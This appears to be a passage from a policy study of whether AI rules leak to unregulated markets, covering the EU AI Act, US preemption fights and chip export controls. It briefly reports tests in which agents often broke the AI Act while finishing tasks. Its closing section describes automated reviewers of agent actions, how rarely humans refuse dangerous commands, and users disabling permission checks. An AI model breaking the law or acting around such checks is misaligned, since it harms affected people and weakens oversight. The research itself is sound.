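Meta had the most trouble, with about 26% of its releases late or missing in the EU. In June 2024 it delayed its AI assistant in Europe after scrutiny from the Irish data protection regulator, and it publicly blamed data protection law (Taylor Wessing, 2024). In March 2025 it released a text-only version there that it had not trained on EU users' data. This is the clearest example of a firm making a separate version for Europe, and Meta did so because of privacy law.

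Competition law has delayed products too. Apple's rebuilt Siri will not launch in the EU with its latest phone software. Apple blames demands that it give rival assistants the same access to the phone as its own. These demands come from the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest technology platforms. Google gave no reason for withholding Spark, but Constantin noted that the company would soon have to let rival assistants do what its own can on Android phones.

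The countries on the exclusion lists also fit privacy law better than the AI Act. Switzerland and the UK are outside the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act, yet OpenAI and Google withheld most of their 2026 agents from both countries. Google also excluded Nigeria, which has its own data protection law. However, a company might also treat Europe as one sales region for convenience. OpenAI stated no European exclusion for dots on its Business Premium plan, which suggests that its concern was with consumers.

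Commentators sometimes blame the AI Act without checking what it covers. When OpenAI delayed a ChatGPT voice feature in the EU in 2024, the press pointed to the Act's ban on systems that infer emotions. Taylor Wessing observed that the ban applies only in workplaces and education. OpenAI released the feature across the EU that October.

Companies may also have political reasons for delay. CEPA, a think tank, reported that many European policymakers suspected American companies of holding products back to undermine the rules, while the companies said they were being prudent. GovAI relied on public sources, including the companies' own explanations, so it could not rule out political motives.

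The study's conclusion about the AI Act may not last. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2026, after the study's data end. Figueiredo (2026) reported that the researchers warned enforcement could create new barriers. The study also counts models rather than the products built from them. It found no late releases of public models in the first five months of 2026, but OpenAI and Google withheld several agents that year. Companies seem to have shifted from delaying models to delaying what they let those models do.

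### Signing the code, and threatening to leave

In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice for developers of general-purpose models, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) calls the code a voluntary route to compliance that doesn't replace the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed it that summer. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

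Companies that refuse to sign the code, such as Meta, must still meet the Act's requirements. They have to show compliance in their own way and can expect closer attention from regulators. Refusals are therefore a smaller problem than they would be under a purely voluntary pact.

Signing it also doesn't guarantee that a company's agents obey the law. Aithos, which tests AI models for legal compliance, put 12 leading models through more than 3,000 tests in which finishing a task could mean breaking the AI Act or data protection law. The models complied in 7% to 54% of cases, according to Digital Watch's *Aithos LARA reveals major AI compliance gaps*. Everyday compliance is probably higher, because these scenarios were designed to create conflicts, but agents covered by the law can still break it.

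The best-known threat to leave the EU came from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in May 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites the Reuters report, "OpenAI May Leave the EU if Regulations Bite". Within days, Altman said the company had no plans to leave. OpenAI has since opened offices in Dublin, Paris and Munich, and in August 2026 it was about to sell advertising in ChatGPT across Europe, according to Euronews' *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (2026).

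No leading developer appears to have left the EU because of the Act, but a company can influence a draft law by threatening to leave, even if it never intends to. A European start-up that moves to San Francisco but still sells in Europe remains subject to the Act, so it has probably moved for investors, staff or customers.

The most abrupt loss of access came when US export controls led Anthropic to pull its Fable model and a limited-access version of Mythos. GovAI suggested that US security concerns may now be a bigger obstacle to European access than regulation.

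### How governments respond to one another's rules

A race to the bottom begins when one government loosens a rule to attract companies. Other governments fear losing companies and loosen their own rules, until all of them have weaker protection than they would have chosen together. This can happen only if companies can gain by moving, or governments at least believe they can.

Large markets can instead spread strict rules to other places. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. California set strict limits on car exhaust, and carmakers that wanted to sell there had to meet them. Once they had designed cleaner cars, they had less reason to oppose strict limits elsewhere, and other states adopted California's standards.

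Anu Bradford, a legal scholar, described a European version in her 2012 article *The Brussels Effect*. She argued that a strict rule spreads beyond its borders when five conditions hold:

1. The market is too big for companies to give up.
2. Its regulators have the skill and power to enforce the rule.
3. Its government wants strict rules.
4. The rule applies to something that can't easily move, such as consumers.
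5. Companies find it cheaper or easier to make one product for the whole world than several.

Companies that adopt the strict version everywhere may also ask their own governments to require it, so that domestic rivals bear the same costs.

The AI Act meets most of these conditions, but whether it meets the last depends on the duty. Firms can easily vary an agent's limits by market, but training a separate model for Europe costs far more. Duties to test a model for dangerous abilities or protect its weights from theft should therefore spread to other markets more easily than limits on what an agent may do for a customer. Most of the benefit of agent rules may stay in the market that requires them.

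Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025) argue in *AI regulation* that governments and companies face a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation. If companies can choose among countries' differing rules, they will favour the weakest. If every country instead enforces its own rules on everyone who sells there, companies have to satisfy many conflicting laws, and some will stay out of smaller markets. Countries with similar interests may agree on common rules to avoid both problems.

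Companies and governments can exploit this trade-off. A developer can warn a strict government that its rules will drive away investment. Once several governments have acted, the developer can ask for a single weak rule to replace the confusing patchwork. A government can use safety, privacy or copyright law to favour its own companies. Lancieri and colleagues expect such conflicts of interest to obstruct harmonization and push some countries towards isolation. Their examples, which come from competition policy, privacy, intellectual property and cloud computing, show that these strategies exist but not how often they succeed.

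### What tax and labour rules show

Tax provides some of the best evidence that governments compete. Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano (2008) studied corporate tax rates in 21 rich countries from 1982 to 1999. When the average rate in other countries fell by one percentage point, a country typically cut its own by about 0.7 points. The average rate across rich countries fell from nearly 50% in the early 1980s to under 35% by 2001.

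The researchers compared countries that let capital move freely with those that restricted it, and found that only the open economies responded to one another's taxes. One would expect this if governments were competing for investment, rather than cutting taxes together because the same economic ideas were fashionable everywhere.

Labour standards also tend to fall in one country when they fall in others, according to a study of 135 countries over 18 years (Davies and Vadlamannati 2013). The link was strongest among countries whose standards were already weak. It was stronger for how governments treated workers in practice than for the laws themselves. For example, a government that fears losing factories can send fewer inspectors without changing its labour code.

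There is also evidence for the upward pull. Perkins and Neumayer (2012) found that developing countries that exported more cars and parts to places with strict emission standards tended to have stricter standards themselves.

Car emission standards are a closer comparison for the AI Act than corporate taxes are, because they too apply to whatever companies sell in the market. A company has to put profits or operations in a low-tax country to benefit from its tax rate, whereas its location makes little difference under the AI Act. The labour study suggests that competition over AI may appear in enforcement and start dates as well as in the text of a law.

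### Why the EU postponed its high-risk duties

The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. Systems built into products such as machinery have until 2 August 2028, a year later than before, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*.

The delay to the AI Act looks at first sight like a government giving in to competition. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, then proposed a delay on 19 November. Negotiators promoted the eventual deal as a way to make it easier to build AI in Europe (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *AI Act*). In a statement on the final vote, the Council called the deal a step towards "a more competitive European Union" (EEAS, *Artificial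 Intelligence*).

Companies also lacked the technical standards that European standards bodies were supposed to write, which companies could follow to show they met the Act's general duties. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains that the Commission had requested the standards in 2023 and they weren't ready. Without the postponement, companies would have faced the duties with no agreed way to meet them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) gives legal uncertainty as the reason for the postponement, which passed by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions.

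The missing standards explain the delay better than a race to the bottom does. The law that introduced the delay also banned apps that make fake nude images of real people, and it kept most of the high-risk duties. It set fixed dates, so companies will have to comply even if the standards are late again. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and wrote that the EU had only gained time. If the EU had been racing to the bottom, it would have loosened the rules more, as she wanted.

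Competition probably still played a part. Late standards could have justified a short extension, but fears about competitiveness made a long one easier to pass. The two causes are hard to separate because companies that wanted lighter rules could truthfully say that the standards were missing. A second postponement after the standards are ready would be much stronger evidence that competition matters.

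The EU also kept the August 2026 start date for the transparency duties and the Commission's enforcement powers, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026) confirmed. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the guidelines would help make chatbots and AI agents more trustworthy.

### Washington and the states

The United States has no general federal law on AI safety. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 coordinates research but creates no comprehensive rules for companies. States have passed their own laws, and Congress has been arguing over whether to stop them.

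In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. According to Abiri, supporters warned that the US would lose the AI race to China without the ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the laws stayed in force unless a court blocked them.

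Later proposals offered federal duties for AI developers in exchange for limits on state laws. In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House published a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

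By September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger version that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, while still overriding state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In about 16 months, the proposals had gone from banning state rules without replacing them to setting a national rule that could be stricter than any state's. Neither draft was law by then.

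The argument for the 2025 ban rested on fear of China, but companies also wanted to avoid fifty different laws, the fragmentation that Lancieri and colleagues describe. This conflict is therefore more than a simple race to the bottom, since a federal rule could end that fragmentation with either a high or a low standard. If the new federal duties turned out weak, overriding the states would be harmful, because no state could then correct them.

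California's experience gives some support to fears of competition. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and be able to shut the models down. OpenAI warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying it could hold back innovation, but he also objected that it regulated models based on their size instead of the risks of how people used them. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law based mainly on disclosure.

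The threat to leave made little legal sense, because SB 1047 would have applied to developers that did business in California even if they were based elsewhere. The threat may have worked anyway, but the dispute ended in a new law, so competition at most made California's rules weaker than they might have been.

New York then followed California. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the act much closer to SB 53. New York kept a stricter deadline for reporting safety incidents, 72 hours compared with California's usual 15 days. Copying SB 53 lowered the act's standard but helped it become law, which extended coverage.

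*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the think tank CSIS of state and foreign laws on the most advanced models, finds that the laws are converging on a common baseline. Developers must write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, look for dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks. Nearly all the laws also require security measures, such as protecting a model's weights from theft. This convergence is evidence against a general race to the bottom, but leading companies were already doing much of this voluntarily, and governments can agree more easily on duties that require little change from the main companies.

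### China's added rules

China has also been adding rules, although loosening them might seem to help it catch up with the United States. It began requiring labels on AI-generated content in September 2025, eleven months before the EU's transparency duties took effect. It has since put binding limits on humanlike AI services and issued its 2026 Opinions on agents.

Domestic aims, particularly the government's long-standing control over what people see online, explain this better than the Brussels effect does, since China acted first on labels. *EADC* (2026), which tests language models against Chinese and European law, contrasts the EU's strict risk-based framework with a Chinese approach that is "inclusive and prudent" and sorts systems into tiers. This approach lets the government restrict some services while promoting others.

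Strict rules don't always sacrifice competitive advantage, because governments can also use regulation as industrial policy. Abiri cites the legal scholar Angela Zhang, who argued that China used its crackdown on internet platforms to push big technology companies towards AI and other core technologies.

### The argument over deregulating for advantage

Abiri argues that governments which drop safety rules to win the AI race leave everyone less safe, including themselves. An invented example shows how this can happen. Two countries have the same safety rule. If only one drops it, that country gains industry worth 3 points from the other. Each country that drops the rule also causes 2 points of harm to both countries, because cyberattacks and dangerous models cross borders. A country therefore gains 1 point overall if it drops the rule alone, but each country loses 4 points if both drop it.

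| | Country B keeps the rule | Country B drops the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A keeps the rule** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −5, B: +1 |
| **Country A drops the rule** | A: +1, B: −5 | A: −4, B: −4 |

A and B are each better off dropping the rule, whatever the other does. So both end up at −4, although they could have stayed at 0.

The result depends on how much industry moves. If the industry that moves is worth only 1 point, a country that drops the rule alone gains 1 and loses 2, for a total of −1. If the other country has already dropped its rule, keeping the rule scores −3 and dropping it scores −4. Keeping the rule is better in both cases. Governments that overestimate leakage can therefore start a race to drop rules even when each would do better by keeping them.

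Abiri thinks a country gains little by giving up safety for speed. He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so any lead would be brief. He also argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that investment flows towards regulated markets. The investment pattern is weak evidence for his view, because rich countries tend to have both large markets and many regulations, and investors may come for the customers.

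Those who fear losing industry reply that regulation is already hurting Europe. Fortune (2025) described a growing innovation gap in Europe that could discourage investment and send talented people to more permissive places. At the Paris AI summit that year, US Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry". Product delays support part of this case, since workers and companies lose out when a useful agent arrives months late, even if no developer moves. But privacy and competition law seem to have caused most of those delays, so weakening agent safety rules would do little to prevent them.

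A short lead could also be worth more than Abiri allows. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a developer a few months ahead might use its models to extend the lead. And if capabilities spread as quickly as he says, the case for deregulating alone is weaker, but one country's safety rule also won't keep a dangerous capability out of the world for long.

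## Export controls on AI chips: whether controlling an input prevents leakage

The AI Act does not apply to a developer that sells nothing in Europe. Export controls can still affect such a developer without its consent by denying it the chips it needs. Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, and only a few companies in a few countries make good ones. The United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since October 2022.

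Export controls on AI chips limit how much computing a Chinese developer can do, but they do not govern how carefully it builds its agents, so they are not safety rules. They are still the best available test of whether a few governments can restrain activity outside their borders by controlling an input.

### Who makes the chips

An AI chip combines logic circuits, which do the calculations, with high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside them and supplies data quickly. The table shows who leads each step of production. The information on China's position comes from Epoch AI's September 2026 study of Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips.

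| Step | Leading companies | Where they are based | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD | United States | Huawei's best chip is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022 |
| Making the logic | TSMC | Taiwan | SMIC fits about half as many transistors into the same area |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | CXMT is about two generations behind and only starting to produce in volume |
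| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML | Netherlands | Chinese equivalents are unlikely until after 2030 |

No country controls every step of making AI chips, but most steps use American technology. The US therefore claims authority over many foreign-made products that depend on that technology, so a Taiwanese factory may need American permission to make a chip for a Chinese customer. Enforcing these rules abroad still requires help from other governments.

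### Four years of tightening and reversals

The October 2022 controls covered advanced chips, equipment for making them and parts for Chinese supercomputers, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*. A year later the US began requiring a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere outside the United States. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, added high-bandwidth memory to them.

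Policy then changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce the rule. In April 2025 the US restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with earlier limits. It lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

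In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to export more powerful chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to China and began judging applications case by case (Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026)). Records that a congressional committee released in November show that companies applied to sell China 3.4 million chips and that the department had approved more than 879,000 by May, which are marked "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026)).

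Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in China in the third quarter but had stopped shipping them by November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). That month the US moved to restrict Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries.

### Smuggling through third countries

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips with the combined computing power of 660,000 H100s into China, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total computing power for AI.

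Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates:

- The researchers added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legal supply chains, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They then allowed for false allegations, for chips that never reached China and for smuggling that nobody had noticed. This gave about 530,000.
- They also multiplied the likely number of dealers in banned chips in China by the number of chips each one might sell. This gave about 700,000.

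The largest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and reporters had found between 10% and 80% of all smuggling. The two estimates are also not fully independent, because some of the same chips probably appear in both. The newsletter ChinaTalk put the total at 452,000, but its estimate and Epoch AI's count of dealers both build on an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

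Two cases account for almost 90% of the 282,000. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. One of them, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege in the indictment that most of the servers went to China, but they trace only $510 million worth.

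The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI includes the missing 50,000 as a possible but unproven diversion.

Trade statistics provide separate evidence consistent with large-scale smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Such figures can also disagree for innocent reasons. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, could document only 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million, but it counted only chips named explicitly in the records it had and considers its total an underestimate.

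The controls did not stop this trade, but they made it more expensive. Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Most of this trade is circumvention rather than leakage, because the buyer hides where a restricted product is going. Wider coverage would do little to reduce it without better checks on where chips end up.

### Renting and building computing power abroad

A Chinese developer can also use American chips without bringing them to China. In March 2025 Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home (Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal). US rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent computing power in this way.

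Nobody knows how much US compute Chinese users rent, because cloud companies don't publish the figure. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts it between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper end looks doubtful because ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports an estimate of 2.7 million for all the compute available to Chinese users, including smuggled chips and rented Western ones. A second estimate, based on how much work Chinese AI services do, came to 2.8 million, though its author admits to a good deal of guesswork.

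The rules were stricter for buying chips than for renting them. After the US abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, it was unclear whether a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary still needed a licence to buy chips. The Commerce Department confirmed in May 2026 that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But a Malaysian company could buy the same chips and rent them to that subsidiary.

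The requirement also applied only to chips going outside the United States. A CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the US had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026)).

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close the rental gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, and data centres that operate as a single network count together. Those already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

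The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned users. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the US considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal.

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, so it has good reason to dislike the rule. Its government nevertheless told data centres to comply, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysia can't offer Chinese developers chips that the US refuses to sell it, whereas Arizona could welcome Uber because Uber brought its own cars. Countries that depend on the US for chips might also join a coalition to get access to them.

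The controls didn't cover renting until November 2026, so they did almost nothing to limit it before then. But a developer can lose access to chips it rents abroad, and can keep using chips it has smuggled into China. By early December the new rule on renting had been in force for just over two weeks, not long enough to show whether Chinese developers would lose much computing power.

### Replacement by Chinese chips

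SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped about 507,000 Ascend AI chips in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. Epoch AI puts production at 800,000 in 2025 and expects 1.5 million in 2026. Because these chips are weaker than Nvidia's, the 2026 total would be equivalent to only 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce that year.

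Memory is Huawei's main constraint. The table breaks down Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 by the memory each group of chips uses.

| Memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A slower type that Chinese companies can make in large volumes | 750,000 |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

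About a third of the chips therefore depend on foreign memory. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million units before the December 2024 controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei had also obtained over 2.9 million logic components made by TSMC, despite the controls. Because of these stocks, Huawei's recent growth is a poor guide to what China can produce by itself. Companies that see a control coming can stockpile first, so the control may have little effect for a year or two.

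Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output, if it had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone. Smuggling ten times as much memory as its Chinese suppliers could provide would raise that share to only 11%.

Export controls have slowed China's efforts to replace foreign AI chips with its own, but have not stopped them. Restrictions on memory and chipmaking equipment seem to have slowed these efforts more than restrictions on finished chips, because a machine can help make chips for years, while a smuggled chip adds only one to China's supply.

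Extra production by Huawei is leakage in the strict sense if Chinese customers buy its chips because they can't get Nvidia's. But no one can calculate a leakage rate without knowing how many chips China would have bought from Nvidia and how many Huawei would have made if the US had never imposed controls. China was already trying to build its own chip industry before 2022.

### Did the controls cause a shortage or create a competitor?

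Supporters argue that the controls have kept Chinese developers short of computing power. Janet Egan of CNAS told TIME that limited access to advanced chips had been the main constraint on China's AI progress. Epoch AI's customs-based figures show that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China, compared with 72% in the United States. Customs records can miss smuggled chips, but Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 were smuggled, only about 3% of the world's stock. A large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the biggest American one.

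Demand for Nvidia's chips supports the same conclusion. The 3.4 million chips in the licence applications would have more than doubled China's computing power if most were H200s, which calculate about as fast as H100s. Customers may buy fewer chips than the applications cover, but companies rarely seek permission to sell products without demand. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips and returned to Nvidia's after Huawei's engineers couldn't complete a training run.

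Critics argue that the controls gave Huawei customers it would otherwise have struggled to win. As Chinese developers move work onto its chips, they find faults, which helps Huawei improve its software and design better hardware. Epoch AI thinks this process, though at an early stage, could speed up Huawei's progress. The Chinese memory maker CXMT may expand its monthly production capacity for high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 wafers at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2028.

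A stronger domestic industry would also make later controls less effective, because a threat to withhold chips gives little leverage over a government that is keeping them out itself. The Chinese government has already felt able to turn American chips away. It restricted the H20 in 2025, and its customs officials initially blocked the H200 in 2026.

The evidence for a shortage is stronger so far. Huawei can't make many more chips until it gets more memory, so extra customers do little to raise its output in the short run. The critics' case is stronger for software and for the next decade. Epoch AI calculates that, in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at least 13 times its 2026 output. That would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

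The US government's reversals make both arguments harder to test. If all 879,000 chips it approved for China had arrived, they would have eased the shortage there by adding roughly as much computing power as everything Huawei was due to make in 2026.

Chinese developers have less computing power, but their best open-weight models trail closed American ones by only a few months. Developers can make up for some of the shortage with more efficient methods, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model benefits from the chips used to train it.

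### How few chips an agent needs

Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. Even Kimi K3 needs only about 1.5 terabytes of memory. A single server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has 2.3 terabytes, enough for the model and some of the data it is working on. At Epoch AI's rough price of $40,000 a chip, the eight chips would cost about $320,000.

That is a lot for a small business, but not for a large company, which could also rent the server. A Chinese company could rent it abroad without a licence problem if the data centre had few other Chinese customers, because eight B300s use only about 4% of the threshold in the November rule. Twelve Huawei chips with 128 gigabytes of memory each could also hold the model, though they would run it more slowly than Nvidia's. Even if each copy took 20 chips, Huawei's 2026 output could run 75,000 copies.

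Smaller models need even less hardware. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 15 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in half a byte, which fits on a high-end gaming graphics card. A model of that size may be good enough to read and pay invoices, so chip controls would do almost nothing to support the approval rule in the payments example.

Chips matter more when someone wants to run many agents at once. A fraudster with one server can run only a limited number, and a company that automates millions of tasks a month needs many servers or a large cloud account. Chip controls could therefore limit the scale of some harms. They could also delay a developer that is short of chips from training a more dangerous model.

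Chip export controls can do little to prevent leakage once any developer has trained a model and published its weights. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the weights of some advanced models, but a November 2026 rule formally removed that control.

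## What the cases have in common and what they imply for AI agents

Researchers have estimated leakage rates for only three of the eight cases: carbon pricing, bank lending and age checks. None of the three involves AI, so any estimate for agents has to rely partly on comparison.

| Rule | Who was outside it | What moved | How much | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon pricing | Producers abroad | Production and investment | Forecasts: 27% on average; trade data: median 3%, mean 14% | Good for trade, thin for investment |
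| British bank capital requirements | Branches of foreign banks | Business loans | About a third | Good, but one country |
| California's testing permits | Companies testing in Arizona | Uber's 16 cars | No rate | One company |
| Age checks on adult sites | Sites that ignored the laws | Viewing time | 50%, or 80% with hidden viewing | Good for adults, over two months |
| AI companies' safety policies | Competitors | Nothing documented | No rate | Policy texts |
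| Safeguards on closed models | Users of open-weight models | An unknown number of refused users | No rate | Good on capability, none on switching |
| EU AI Act | Developers with no European customers | No leading developer | No rate | Good on launch dates, none on customers |
| US chip controls | Smugglers, foreign data centres, Chinese chipmakers | Chips and rented computing power | 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled | Rough estimates, mostly of circumvention |

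### What separates large leakage from small

Among the cases with a leakage rate, leakage was highest where moving was easiest. A viewer can open another website in seconds, and a company can borrow from a foreign branch in the same city, but a steelmaker may keep a mill running for decades. The cases with more leakage also had closer substitutes. XVideos is free and much like Pornhub, whereas foreign steel has to be shipped across a border or an ocean. Because ease of moving and closeness of substitutes vary together, three cases can't show which matters more.

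The cost of complying with a rule predicts leakage less well than one might expect. Uber left California over a $200 permit. In the carbon forecasts, Chen and colleagues found that neither a higher carbon price nor a stricter emissions target was associated with significantly more leakage. One possible reason is that a burden drives activity elsewhere only if it falls on someone who can leave. Free permits spared European mills most of the carbon price, while viewers themselves had to hand over an ID for age checks. With AI agents, the provider pays for a safety filter's computing, but the customer has to spend time on approvals. Approvals are therefore more likely to drive customers away, even if the filter is the larger burden overall.

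It also matters whether a rule applies based on who regulates the seller or where the customer is. British capital requirements depended on who regulated the lender, so a foreign branch in London escaped them. The AI Act and the age-check laws apply wherever the customer is, so relocating doesn't exempt a seller. These laws are still hard to enforce against some foreign sellers. Viewers moved to the Czech sites because American states had no quick way to make those sites comply. European regulators can threaten OpenAI's offices and advertising revenue in Europe, but they have much less leverage over a developer that gives its weights away and sells nothing there. Chip controls can restrict such a developer through its suppliers, but only while it still needs their chips.

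Most of the estimates also cover periods when people had little time to adjust. The British study followed banks for about a year after each change, and the age-check study followed viewers for two months. Leakage can grow later as mills wear out and open-weight models catch up. Enforcement can also improve, as when Texas had a court lock a foreign site's domain name. For agents, early figures are more likely to be too low than too high, because an open-weight model can match a closed one within months and lawsuits usually take longer.

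Customers can easily replace an agent that does simple office work, so how many leave will depend heavily on how much the constraint bothers them.

### What safety constraints cost agents

Human approval slows agents down more visibly than any other constraint, and the best data on it comes from coding agents. These usually work in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer where they can do little damage. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a sample of 10,000 actions by agents at OpenAI, of which 720 reached outside the sandbox. Under manual approval, each of those 720 would have interrupted a person. OpenAI had a separate agent review them instead, and it rejected seven. The original agent found a safer way to proceed in four of those cases, so a person had to step in only three times.

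Anthropic has made a similar automated reviewer the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. Business customers who adopted the reviewer complete about 25% more code changes. They may have been more productive to begin with, so the reviewer probably accounts for only part of the difference.

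Manual approval seems to have added little safety for the effort it took. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and each saw, at some point, a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, while the automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They had none of their own files at stake, so a company's accountant might be more careful with real money. But ordinary Claude Code users approve 97% of requests. They reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before starting work, which suggests that people review requests more carefully when an agent asks about something larger.

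Many users switched the approvals off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks disabled, and Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated Codex users turned to the full-access mode or wrote rules that let the agent run almost anything. These users avoided the constraint without changing providers. If a law removed the setting, some of them would presumably look for an agent that still had it.

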